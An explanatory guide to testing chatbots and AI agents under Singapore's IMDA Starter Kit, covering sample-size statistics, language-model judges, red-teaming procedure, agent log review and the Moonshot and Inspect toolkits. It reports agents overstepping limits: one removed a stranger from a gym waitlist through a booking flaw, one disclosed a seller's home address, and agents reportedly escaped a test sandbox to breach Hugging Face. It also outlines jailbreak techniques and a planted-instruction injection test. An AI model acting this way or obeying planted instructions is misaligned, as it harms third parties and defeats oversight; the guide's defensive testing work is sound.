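Suppose an insurer's chatbot answers 50 prompts about self-harm without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 50 clean answers is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), which is 5.8%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above 5.8% at 95% confidence, but nothing lower. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

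| Prompts, all answered safely | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

If a chatbot passes every prompt, dividing three by the number of prompts gives the approximate upper limit of its failure rate at 95% confidence. IMDA's minimum sample sizes are large enough to detect a chatbot that fails often, but too small to show that failures are rare. Moonshot's 100 prompts per hazard are also too few, because a chatbot that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of about 3%, thirty times the limit for "Excellent".

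These figures assume that the tester drew the prompts at random from the questions the chatbot will face, but in practice people write the prompts for the test. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write hostile prompts, so a chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 2% of them won't necessarily give unsafe answers to 2% of its customers. The rate is probably far lower for ordinary customers and may be far higher for a determined attacker.

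The figures are also accurate only if the prompts are unrelated. If a chatbot fails on "How do I cancel my policy?", it will probably fail on the same question with a spelling mistake. Let *m* be the number of versions of each original question and *ρ* the correlation between their results. Then *n* prompts are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) unrelated ones. With five versions of each question and a correlation of 0.6, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 unrelated ones. Testers who generate thousands of prompts from a small initial set should therefore report the size of that set.

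### When the score is close to the pass mark

Suppose the pass mark is 95% and the chatbot gives acceptable answers to 190 of 200 prompts. Its score is exactly 95%, but another 200 prompts of the same kind might have produced 186 passes, or 194. A confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result. If testers calculated 95% intervals for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for percentages, works well even when nearly every answer passes:

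(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the measured pass rate, *n* is the number of prompts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 190 passes in 200, the interval is centred at 94.2% with a margin of 3.1 percentage points, so it runs from about 91.0% to 97.3%. Because this range includes the 95% mark, the test hasn't shown whether the chatbot meets it.

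A deployer could insist that the whole interval lie above 95%. On 200 prompts, that takes at least 197 passes, and a test this small would often fail good products. A chatbot with a true pass rate of 97%, comfortably good enough, would get 197 or more only about 15% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the same rule requires 1,920 passes, or 96%, and the chatbot would meet it more than 99% of the time.

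IMDA tells testers to compare the score with the threshold for an initial verdict and to use confidence intervals in the later analysis. The test plan should specify before the first run whether the score itself or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach the threshold. A chatbot with 190 passes would reach it on the score but not on the lower end of the interval.

### The 10,000-prompt error

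In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote that testers need about 10,000 prompts per risk category to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. IMDA repeats this figure in a footnote to the Starter Kit, but the correct number is about nine times higher.

The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* prompts is, as before, *c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Rearranging gives the number of prompts needed for confidence *c*:

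*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.0001 and *c* = 0.9999, this is −9.2103 divided by −0.000100005, or about 92,100 prompts. Even 95% confidence would take about 30,000 prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the tester should expect one failure on average, but the chance of seeing any is only 63%, so more than a third of such tests would miss the problem.

The published figure would be about right for a failure rate of 0.1%, which 10,000 prompts would detect with better than 99.99% confidence. Mohiuddin argues that testers can't find rare failures by brute force and need to search for them more cleverly, and the corrected number strengthens his argument. But a deployer who used the footnote to plan a test would commission one with far too few prompts.

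### Repeating prompts and adding new ones

The score can change from one run to the next even when the prompts are fixed. Three of the pilot's participants named this as a difficulty. IMDA recommends running a test several times, at least on a representative part of the dataset, and reporting how much the results vary.

This variation between runs is separate from sampling error, which comes from the choice of prompts. Repeating a test on the same prompts reduces only the error from variation between runs. With *n* prompts and *k* runs of each, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured failure rate and the true one) is √(*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)), where *B* is the variance in failure rates between prompts and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same prompt.

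Suppose a chatbot fails half the time on one prompt in ten and never on the others, so its overall failure rate is 5%. *B* is then 0.0225 and *W* is 0.025. A tester who asks 2,000 different prompts once each gets a standard error of 0.49 percentage points. Asking 200 prompts ten times each also yields 2,000 answers, but the standard error is 1.12 points. If the tester enters those 2,000 answers into the Wilson formula as though each came from a different prompt, the interval will be less than half as wide as it should be.

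In an extreme case, a chatbot might fail the same ten of 200 prompts every time and so score 95% in every run. IMDA describes a narrow confidence interval across runs as a sign of more trustworthy performance, and here the interval would have zero width. The tester would still not know whether the true rate was closer to 91% or 97%, because a different 200 prompts could give a different score. When the aim is a precise overall rate, testing new prompts is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones.

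Repeated runs also reveal prompts that fail only occasionally and are easy to miss in a single run. Resaro suggested repeated runs of the airline assistant as future work, partly to help identify questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

### Language models as judges

Testers can't read tens of thousands of answers themselves, so they use a language model for much of the grading. In the pilot, they used one for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications; the AI Verify Foundation's report gives both figures. The judge model receives the prompt, the answer and the grading criteria, and returns a verdict.

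IMDA warns that judges may favour longer answers and give inconsistent verdicts across runs. A judge may also fail to recognise the kind of harm it is supposed to detect. In another guest article in the pilot report, Leigh Bates of PwC adds that a judge could be biased if it uses the same model as the application, or one from the same family, though PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

To make its judge reliable, MLCommons combined the verdicts of several models so that no single developer's model would decide the result. For training examples, two companies had three people label each chatbot answer as acceptable or not, with the majority deciding. MLCommons also measured how uncertain each model was about a verdict using entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each label. Entropy is highest when the model gives "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability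 and close to zero when it gives one label nearly all the probability. By setting thresholds on this figure, MLCommons could accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed failures, or the reverse.

Ghosh and colleagues found that grader error was the largest source of uncertainty they had observed, but thought other sources might also be substantial. They had designed the grader to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, and as a result it flagged many safe answers as unsafe. The error band around a chatbot's score can span more than one grade. MLCommons also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a system's safeguards. It lists the error rates of that benchmark's grader as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

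Testers check a judge's accuracy by having experts label a sample of the same answers, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts. The testers then calculate what share of the bad answers the judge caught and what share of the good answers it wrongly flagged. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these two rates because, if 4% of a chatbot's answers are bad, a judge that approves everything will still agree with the experts 96% of the time.

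The sample needs enough bad answers to measure the catch rate. Among 200 answers drawn at random from that chatbot, only about eight would be bad, so the tester should add failures from other sources. The experts' labels can also be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that their raters needed clearer instructions and that more people should rate each answer. For suicide and self-harm, MLCommons brought in a Stanford psychiatry group to look for dangerous replies that an ordinary rater might miss.

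### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge flags 8% of a chatbot's answers as failures. Calibration has shown that it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. If *q* is the share of answers flagged, *s* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the true failure rate is:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%. At that rate, 40 out of 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good answers, so 60% of its 80 flags are false alarms. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. A judge can also understate the failure rate. One that caught half of the failures and raised no false alarms would report 2% when the true rate was 4%.

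The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the calibration. If the tester estimated the 5% false-alarm rate from 100 good answers, its 95% interval runs from about 2.2% to 11.2%, and the corrected failure rate could be between zero and about 7.5%. With 1,000 good answers, the range for the corrected failure rate narrows to between 2.0% and 5.5%. Neither range includes the uncertainty in the catch rate or in the 8%. The calibration also has to use answers like the ones in the test, because a judge that grades one chatbot's short refusals accurately may misgrade another's long explanations.

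Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms have much less effect on AILuminate's grades, because the same judge also inflates the score of the reference system. This helps less with very safe chatbots, since shared false alarms push the ratio of a chatbot's flagged answers to the reference's towards one. If the reference truly fails 4% of the time and a better chatbot only 1%, the chatbot has a quarter of the reference's failures and deserves "Very Good". With the error rates from the example above, however, the judge would flag 8% of the reference's answers and 5.75% of the chatbot's, a ratio of 0.72, and the grade would be "Good".

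Judge errors also affect the "Excellent" grade, which depends on the chatbot's own score. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned that grade under version 1.0 of the safety benchmark. Judge errors may partly explain this, because even a perfect chatbot would miss the grade if the judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 500.

### Leaked test questions

Language models learn from internet text, which may include published test questions and answers. A model that has seen them can score well without having the qualities the test is meant to measure. A deployer can cause the same problem by adjusting an application's filters until it passes a public test.

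MLCommons publicly releases only a tenth of its practice prompts and keeps the official ones secret. It also holds prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official test. The exact models in its judge are secret too, because a developer who had them could use them as a filter and get a perfect score for a chatbot that wasn't perfectly safe. The firm Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for many models, keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. In Moonshot's version of AILuminate, however, both the prompts and the grader are public.

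A tester who suspects a leak can compare scores on public and unseen prompts. Suppose a chatbot passes 98% of 200 public prompts and 91% of 200 new ones. The gap is 7 points and its standard error is about 2.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two sets must be equally difficult, however, because harder new prompts could also produce the gap. MLCommons deals with this by drawing its practice and official prompts at random from the same pool.

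Custom tests can leak as well. Singapore Airlines had already used its internal questions to improve the assistant before Resaro tested it, and altered versions of those questions made up about a third of Resaro's dataset. The assistant may have done better on that third than it would have on entirely new questions. Reporting separate scores for that third and the rest would help readers check whether it did.

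When prompts are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes or see whether they suit a particular product. A hospital can read Moonshot's prompts and decide that half of them are irrelevant, but it has to rely on MLCommons' description of the official AILuminate test.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark can be secret, large and well graded and still not measure what its name suggests. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the developers of the predecessor to MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark had identified a collection of problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on these for AILuminate 1.0, and many further problems emerged in the following months.

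For example, graders in AILuminate's specialised advice category check whether an answer on health, law, finance or elections contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true. A chatbot that recommended ten times the correct dose of a drug and added "please consult a doctor" could pass. The rule makes sense for a general chatbot, because disclaimers are much easier to grade consistently than medical facts. However, a hospital would be wrong to treat a good grade in this category as evidence of medical accuracy.

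Tests that count only refusals favour a model that refuses everything. To avoid this, the new safety index for models in *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. For applications, IMDA points to XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. But an airline's assistant may decline to explain how to kill a computer process simply because the question is off topic, so the deployer needs harmless questions that its own application should answer.

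Benchmarks with different names may measure much the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method from exam design that estimates the properties of both questions and test-takers. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A report that lists passes on five safety benchmarks may therefore contain much less independent evidence than it appears to. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, also examines benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure.

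Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten prompts, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough to estimate its full score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. This works because the researchers already had many other models' answers to each prompt. A hospital with one chatbot and a new set of questions has no such data, and ten safe answers in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of 26%.

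## Red teaming and testing agents to a written procedure

A benchmark finds only the failures its designers thought to test for. Testers use red teaming to look for others. A red teamer reads each answer before deciding what to try next, so no two exercises are quite the same. Adapting in this way helps testers find faults but makes their results hard to compare.

### What red teaming adds to a fixed test

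Suppose an insurer's claims chatbot has passed every prompt in a privacy benchmark. A red teamer notices that it greets returning customers by name, asks how it knows the name, and after eight or nine messages gets it to describe another customer's claim. Nobody could have written those messages in advance, because each one depended on the chatbot's previous answer.

IMDA recommends red teaming for blind spots like this one and for long conversations, where an application may become less safe as messages accumulate. It also recommends red teaming for subjective harms, such as sarcasm and coded language, that are hard to judge with a fixed test.

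IMDA adds that an organisation without the resources to build a benchmark can use red teaming instead. The organisation would learn less about how often ordinary customers will see a failure, because red teamers choose prompts that are likely to cause one.

IMDA's approach to red teaming includes benign versions, in which testers enter harmless or confusing prompts and often imitate real users. In late 2024 it ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence in which experts from nine Asian countries, working in their own languages, tested language models for regional stereotypes. They found that cultural bias was not uncommon even in everyday use. Gender bias was the most frequent kind, largely in caregiving situations. A team that only tried to break the models' safeguards could easily have missed these biases.

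The AI Verify Foundation used "red teaming" more narrowly in its 2025 pilot, counting simulation separately. A deployer who orders "red teaming" should therefore say whether it wants attacks, simulated customers or both.

Cybersecurity red teaming is a different service that typically covers the wider technology around an application, including whether an intruder could tamper with the system or take it offline. IMDA's guidance concerns the content the application produces. The two overlap when an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the application will read. IMDA outlines a test for this but says its guidance should not replace cybersecurity testing.

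### Planning the exercise

The plan begins with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the application, what they want and what access they have. For an insurer's chatbot, this might be a customer with an ordinary account who wants to see someone else's claim. An employee who has read the chatbot's standing instructions is a more dangerous attacker, and the team should test and report that case separately.

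The threat model also determines what counts as a successful attack. If the chatbot reveals a stranger's name but nothing about the claim, one tester might record a success and another a failure. The parties should agree on how to score such cases before the first attempt.

They then choose the team. IMDA distinguishes AI experts, who know common attack techniques, from domain experts, who recognise harmful answers, and from the people who will use the product. Adversarial tests need more technical testers, while a search for unknown problems may need a mixture. The insurer might pair two technical testers with a claims handler, who would notice if a polite, fluent answer promised cover that the policy excludes. IMDA also advises employers to protect red teamers from distressing material, for example by limiting how long they work on it.

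The techniques include role play, disguised wording, emotional persuasion, gradual escalation over a conversation and switching between languages. IMDA suggests trying several techniques of varying difficulty for the same goal. The insurer can then see whether anyone could access a stranger's claim just by asking, or only a skilled and patient attacker could.

### The attempt budget

In its general chapter on red teaming, IMDA sets no number of attempts, so the deployer and the tester have to agree on one. The number has a large effect on the result. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the formula for catching a bad answer in repeated tries also gives the chance of at least one successful attack:

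| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

A report that a team broke the chatbot, or failed to, can't be interpreted without knowing how many attempts the team made. A weak team with a 1% chance of success per attempt is more likely to succeed at least once in 100 attempts than a strong team with a 5% chance is in ten.

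The parties also need to define an attempt. A tester who holds 100 conversations of 20 messages each could report 100 attempts or 2,000. Counting conversations makes sense if the attack builds up gradually, but the report should then also give the maximum conversation length. IMDA lists the number of turns before an unsafe response as a separate metric.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the team has 50 goals, each to obtain a different customer's record. Attempts succeed 20% of the time for each of five records and never for the other 45. The average success rate is 2%, as in the middle row of the table, but after 100 attempts at each goal the team will have only the five vulnerable records, which is 10% of the total rather than 87%. The report should break down the results by goal so that readers can see this.

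Success rates can also mislead because testers learn as they go. A team might fail 60 times, find a trick that works on the 61st attempt, and repeat it successfully in the remaining 39. Its success rate is 40%, but the useful finding is that the chatbot has one weakness, which the team took 61 attempts to find and could then exploit every time.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to use up the budget. Stopping at the first success uses less of it, and is reasonable if one success is enough to block the launch, but it makes the success rate misleading. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and many teams each stop at their first success and report one divided by their number of attempts. The reported rates will average −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*), or about 8%, which is four times the true rate, because teams that succeed early by luck report very high rates.

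A team searching for unknown problems could instead stop when new kinds of failure become rare. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a team has found 40 failures of nine kinds, and four of those kinds occurred only once, the chance is about 4/40, or 10%. This estimate assumes that the team keeps testing in the same way, so it may be too low if a new tester tries a different approach.

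### Grading, logging and retesting

IMDA advises a simple scoring system because red teamers and graders find it hard to apply a complicated one consistently. A yes-or-no score is enough to decide whether an attack succeeded, but the insurer also needs to know how much damage each successful attack could do. For example, if 30 attacks produce rude jokes and one leaks a medical record, all 31 count as successes, but only the leak is likely to delay the launch. IMDA recommends reviewing failures individually because a high overall score can hide a few critical ones.

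The red teamers, an independent person or a language model can grade the answers. Red teamers who want to look productive have a reason to count doubtful cases as successes. If a language model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its decisions, as with benchmarks.

The log should contain every attempt, including the failures, since a success rate can't be calculated without them. For each attempt, the tester should record the whole conversation, the version of the application, the type of account, the goal and the technique. The hours spent are also worth recording, because 100 hurried attempts and 100 carefully prepared ones count the same toward the attempt budget.

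After a repair, the tester should repeat the successful attacks and try new ones, because a developer can block the wording of one attack without fixing the weakness behind it. If an attack worked 2% of the time and the repair did nothing, there is a 13% chance that 100 further attempts would all fail. The tester needs 149 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. If the repair changed the standing instructions, IMDA recommends rerunning the full test set.

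### What a procedure can standardise

Two firms can agree on a threat model, access, budget, definition of success and stopping rule, but they can't standardize how inventive their testers are. If one firm finds nothing in 500 attempts, the chatbot may be robust, or the firm's attacks may have been unimaginative.

One way to make red teaming easier to repeat is to standardise the attacks. IMDA describes how AIDX did much of this when it tested Fourtitude's customer-service chatbots. Fourtitude supplied 68 questions on culture, race, religion and general safety. AIDX used language models to turn these into 680 adversarial prompts, used a program to combine the prompts with ten attack techniques, and calculated an overall safety score from the share of attacks that succeeded. Another firm with the same prompts and program could repeat the test closely.

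However, a test with attacks written in advance is close to a benchmark. The tester can't react to the chatbot's responses, and coverage depends heavily on the original 68 questions. IMDA's account is also unclear about whether each chatbot faced 680 attempts, or 6,800 if every prompt was combined with every technique.

MLCommons is taking a similar approach with its draft jailbreak benchmark, which applies attack techniques to the prompts from its ordinary safety benchmark. The results on the plain prompts serve as a baseline. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 3% of the plain prompts and 20% of the same prompts under attack, the attacks account for 17 percentage points. A chatbot that rises from 18% to 20% has the same score under attack, but it was already giving nearly as many unsafe answers without the attacks.

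Automated red teaming keeps more of the freedom to react to replies. A language model writes an attack, reads the reply and revises the attack, repeatedly. Prism Eval used a tool of this kind on Changi Airport's public chatbot, covering six categories of unwanted behaviour, with another language model scoring the replies. Firms that use the same tool, settings and number of rounds are equally inventive only in the sense that the same software generates their attacks, and they all miss the attacks it misses. IMDA notes that future tests of the airport chatbot would benefit from more techniques specific to its context.

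The testing firm Advai used both standard and human-written attacks to test CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks possible scams. It used 300 samples from one public benchmark and 100 from another, among other material, then added 386 prompts written by people, some of which imitated the subtle tricks of real scams. IMDA concludes that the public benchmarks gave broad coverage, but that tests written for the context were essential for finding weaknesses particular to CheckMate. Its summary gives no success rates for the different sets, so the case supports using both kinds of attack but doesn't show how much more the human testers found.

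A sensible procedure would therefore divide the attempts. For example, the insurer could assign 300 to a standard set of attacks, which a second firm can repeat, and 200 to whatever the team thinks of. The report should give the two sets of results separately, because only those from the standard set are comparable between firms. The other results show what this particular team found.

### Should testers publish the procedure?

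A developer who knows the procedure can prepare for it. If the testers announce six categories of attack, the developer may strengthen the filters for those six and neglect other kinds. The chatbot would then do better in the test than against a real attacker, whose methods the developer doesn't know in advance.

Much of a developer's preparation for testing is desirable. If a developer learns that testers will try to extract other customers' claims and removes the chatbot's access to them, the product is safer. Preparing for particular prompts is the problem. Testers can prevent it by publishing the goals, budget, access and definition of success while keeping the prompts private, as MLCommons does with its official tests.

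Even publishing the red team's attempt limit can help a developer cheat. A developer that knows the team has 100 attempts per goal might lock an account after 50 suspicious messages, which protects the system only if attackers can't quickly open another account. The threat model should specify how many accounts an attacker can use, and the team should keep some goals secret until the exercise is over.

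Secret attacks, like secret benchmark prompts, are hard for outsiders to check. The tester can reduce this problem by showing the prompts to the deployer in confidence and describing the techniques in general terms in the public report. On balance, the procedure should be public, because outsiders can't interpret the success rate without it.

### Why agents need a different test

An AI agent is an application that uses tools, such as a payment system or an email account, to carry out tasks with little human supervision. On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. Chee reports that IMDA developed the kit in consultation with government agencies, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI.

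At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who looked only at the user's request and the resulting booking might have recorded a success. Another agent, handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

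Testers who follow the kit therefore examine both the outcome and how the agent reached it. According to Chee, they check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and what decisions it made. They also check for erroneous or unauthorised actions, whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and whether the safeguards worked.

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If it takes 20 steps and has a 1% chance of error at each, independently of the others, 18% of its tasks will contain at least one error. Some of these errors will not show in the final result.

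### The four steps of the agent kit

AsiaOne lists the kit's four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing the results and logs, and continuous monitoring and retesting. Suppose the insurer replaces its chatbot with an agent that can read claims, email customers and pay up to $500 without approval.

To identify the risks, the insurer can start with the actions the agent could take. IMDA's governance framework for agents says that risk depends on the range of those actions, whether they are reversible, and how much autonomy the agent has. The insurer may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but it can't undo the disclosure of a medical report to a stranger. The framework suggests limiting an agent's access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. If the agent never needs medical reports to settle small claims, removing its access to them is better than testing whether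 it handles them well.

The test design should include ordinary claims, ambiguous ones and deliberate attacks. IMDA's earlier kit for language-model applications suggests testing for attacks hidden in documents by planting instructions in material the application will read and then making a normal request. The insurer's tester could hide an instruction to approve the claim in a repair invoice, ask the agent to process the invoice, and see whether it treats the instruction as data or obeys it.

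These tests should run on a copy of the system with invented customers and no real money. The copy also needs secure boundaries. According to Chee, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face, an online repository of AI software, to complete a task.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* shows how testers can break one broad risk into specific failures. The institute, whose work fed into the agent kit, tested three models as agents and distinguished several ways of mishandling sensitive data. An agent may overlook who will receive a message and send internal notes to an outsider, or it may fail to understand the organisation's rules about what counts as sensitive. The institute acknowledges that these categories can overlap, for instance when company policy requires staff to mark certain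 documents as internal and keep them from third parties.

If grading categories overlap, several people grading the results may put the same error in different categories. In its lessons from an exercise in testing agents, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends categories that don't overlap, guidance for ambiguous cases, and repeated testing of the instructions given to a language-model judge. It also found a simple pass or fail inadequate for assessing an agent's whole course of action.

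### Testing by log

The evidence for the kit's third step is the log, a record of each tool the agent used, with the inputs and results. Notes from an AI Verify Foundation event, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI systems in the real world*, treat logging and tracing every step as a requirement from the first day. The insurer's log for one small claim might look like this:

| Step | Action | Finding |
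|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the claim of customer A | Permitted |
| 2 | Verify customer A's identity | Required before payment |
| 3 | Open the medical report of customer B | Breach |
| 4 | Check customer A's policy | Required before payment |
| 5 | Pay customer A $400 | Correct amount and recipient |

An agent can make the correct payment and send customer A an accurate email about it, but open a stranger's medical report along the way. Only the log would show this error. Such cases may be common. *Testing Multi-Turn Agent Trajectories in CI* (Daily AI in Testing Briefing, 2026), a set of notes for software testers, cites a study called AgenTest as finding that about 60% of logic bugs in agents' multi-step conversations leave no error in the final database. Because this figure is a share of bugs, it doesn't measure how often agents go wrong.

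An agent may have several legitimate ways to settle a claim, so testers should not expect every log to match a single sequence of steps. Daily AI in Testing Briefing recommends checking only that the essential steps occur in the right order, with any number of other steps between them. For the insurer, identity and policy checks must come before payment, and all three steps must concern the same customer. Ordinary software can check this exactly. According to the Briefing, language-model judges do not reliably notice when an agent has swapped one identification number for another.

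This check alone would pass the log above, because the log contains all the essential steps in order. The tester also needs a list of forbidden actions, such as opening another customer's records. A person or a language model still has to make some judgements, such as whether an email to a garage revealed more about the customer than necessary.

The software around the agent has to produce the log, since the agent's own summary may leave out a mistake. UK AISI recommends also capturing the agent's written reasoning, because it can reveal unsafe thinking even when the task ends harmlessly. A tester can use that reasoning to decide where to look, but should base the verdict on the recorded actions, because the written reasoning may not be the real cause of what the agent did.

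In the fourth step, the insurer keeps checking logs after launch and repeats the tests when the agent changes. Adding a tool warrants a retest even if the model and its instructions stay the same. For example, an agent that opens the wrong medical report breaches one customer's privacy inside the company, but once it has a tool for emailing attachments, the same mistake can send the report to a stranger.

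## Running tests on a toolkit and recording them

A tester with hundreds of prompts will normally use a toolkit to send them and grade the replies. The toolkit also affects how much evidence is available to anyone who wants to repeat the test. In Singapore the obvious choice is Moonshot. Another option is Inspect, which UK AISI built for its own evaluations. Both are open-source, so anyone can use them for free and read the code.

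### How Moonshot handles a prompt

A tester may want to know whether an insurer's chatbot will produce abusive text. Moonshot defines each test in a "recipe", a short file that names the test's parts. AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*, which describes version 0.4.10, includes a recipe that could test this by giving the application a toxic phrase to continue.

Moonshot inserts the phrase from the recipe's dataset into a prompt template, which is fixed wording that here asks for a completed sentence. A connector then sends the prompt to the chatbot and collects the reply. The AI Verify Foundation supplies connectors for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but testers have to write their own for an application on a deployer's server. A badly written connector can spoil the test by contacting the language model directly, which bypasses the insurer's filters, or by sending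 every prompt in one conversation, so that each reply may depend on the earlier ones.

The grader in this recipe is a toxicity classifier, a program that recognises abusive text. After it has classified every reply, the metric converts the results into a score from 0 to 100, and a grading scale converts the score into a letter. Scores from 0 to 19 get an A. If the score is the percentage of toxic replies, a chatbot that was abusive 19% of the time would get the top grade. The insurer should therefore compare the score with its own threshold and ignore the letter.

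Moonshot presents the results in a report with charts and saves them in a data file. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, this file contains each prompt, its reply and the grader's evaluation. The tester should keep the file, because nobody can check the grading from the charts.

### Moonshot's tests for the Starter Kit

Moonshot groups recipes into "cookbooks". AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists one for each of four risks:

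| Cookbook | Tests and number of prompts | How Moonshot grades them |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | MMLU, a general-knowledge test (17,487); Facts About Singapore (276) | Mostly multiple-choice answers |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate (900 across nine hazards); Singapore Safety Questions (59); Real Toxicity Prompts (198,884) | LlamaGuard-2-8B for AILuminate; other automatic graders for the rest |
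| Data disclosure | AILuminate's privacy prompts (100) | GPT-4o, an OpenAI model |
| Adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval Prompt Injections 3 (251) | GPT-4o |

IMDA considers bias, the Starter Kit's fifth risk, too dependent on context for a public benchmark, and Moonshot has no cookbook for it. The same is true of data leakage. The privacy prompts might show whether the insurer's chatbot will help someone find a stranger's address, but not whether it will reveal another customer's claim.

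IMDA explains that the foundation paired AILuminate with LlamaGuard-2-8B because this grader missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives. Users can choose how many prompts to run and can substitute another grader, for example to count refusals instead of harmful answers. Two firms that report scores from the same cookbook may therefore have run different tests.

IMDA also offers a version of Moonshot for automatic testing during development. It comes as a Docker image, which packages the program with the other software it needs, and developers start it with a single command. The first tests are for question-and-answer applications. If the insurer's developers change the chatbot's standing instructions, their release system can run the tests before customers see the new version. This is first-party testing, but it can catch a new fault months before the next outside test. An outside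 tester should still use different prompts, since the developers will have adjusted the chatbot to pass these tests.

The main version of Moonshot was 0.7.6 and still in beta on 3 February 2026, the date of the last code change listed in AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*. The software directory depscope's *aiverify-moonshot* still listed 0.7.6 as the newest package in May. IMDA describes the development version as generally available, so a report that says only "tested with Moonshot" does not show which version the tester used.

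### Inspect, agents and sandboxes

An Inspect test has three main parts, according to UK AISI's *Inspect*. The dataset holds the prompts, the "solver" carries out the steps that produce an answer, and the "scorer" grades it. A solver can be a single question to a model or a long task for an agent that uses tools. Testers can also connect agents built with other software. This makes Inspect better suited than Moonshot's Starter Kit cookbooks to testing an agent that opens claims and pays customers.

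Such an agent needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage real systems. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the agent requests. Testers can use Docker for simple environments, Kubernetes for more complex ones, and Proxmox, which creates separate virtual computers, for high-risk tests. They choose the level of isolation based on the agent's tools, its network access and its chances of breaking into the host computer. UK AISI acknowledges that a future agent might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

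UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. METR, another evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted its sandboxing tools. These expert users mainly study advanced models and agents, so their choice is weaker evidence that Inspect suits a firm testing a shop's chatbot.

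Inspect's developers also release updates much more often. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 versions between 6 and 31 October, ending with 0.3.287. A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains the library, released *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) on 23 November. It requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, so a tester who wants to rerun an old test may need old versions of both.

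### What Inspect records

Inspect writes a log for every run. The fields, listed in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, include the date, the dataset, the model and its settings, the graders and the number of runs. The log can also record the exact version of the test code, whether that code had changes not yet saved to its history, and the versions of supporting software. A tester using Moonshot should check whether its data file covers these details and record any that are missing.

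By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchanges with a model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. A tester who may need to prove exactly what it sent should turn on full logging before the run.

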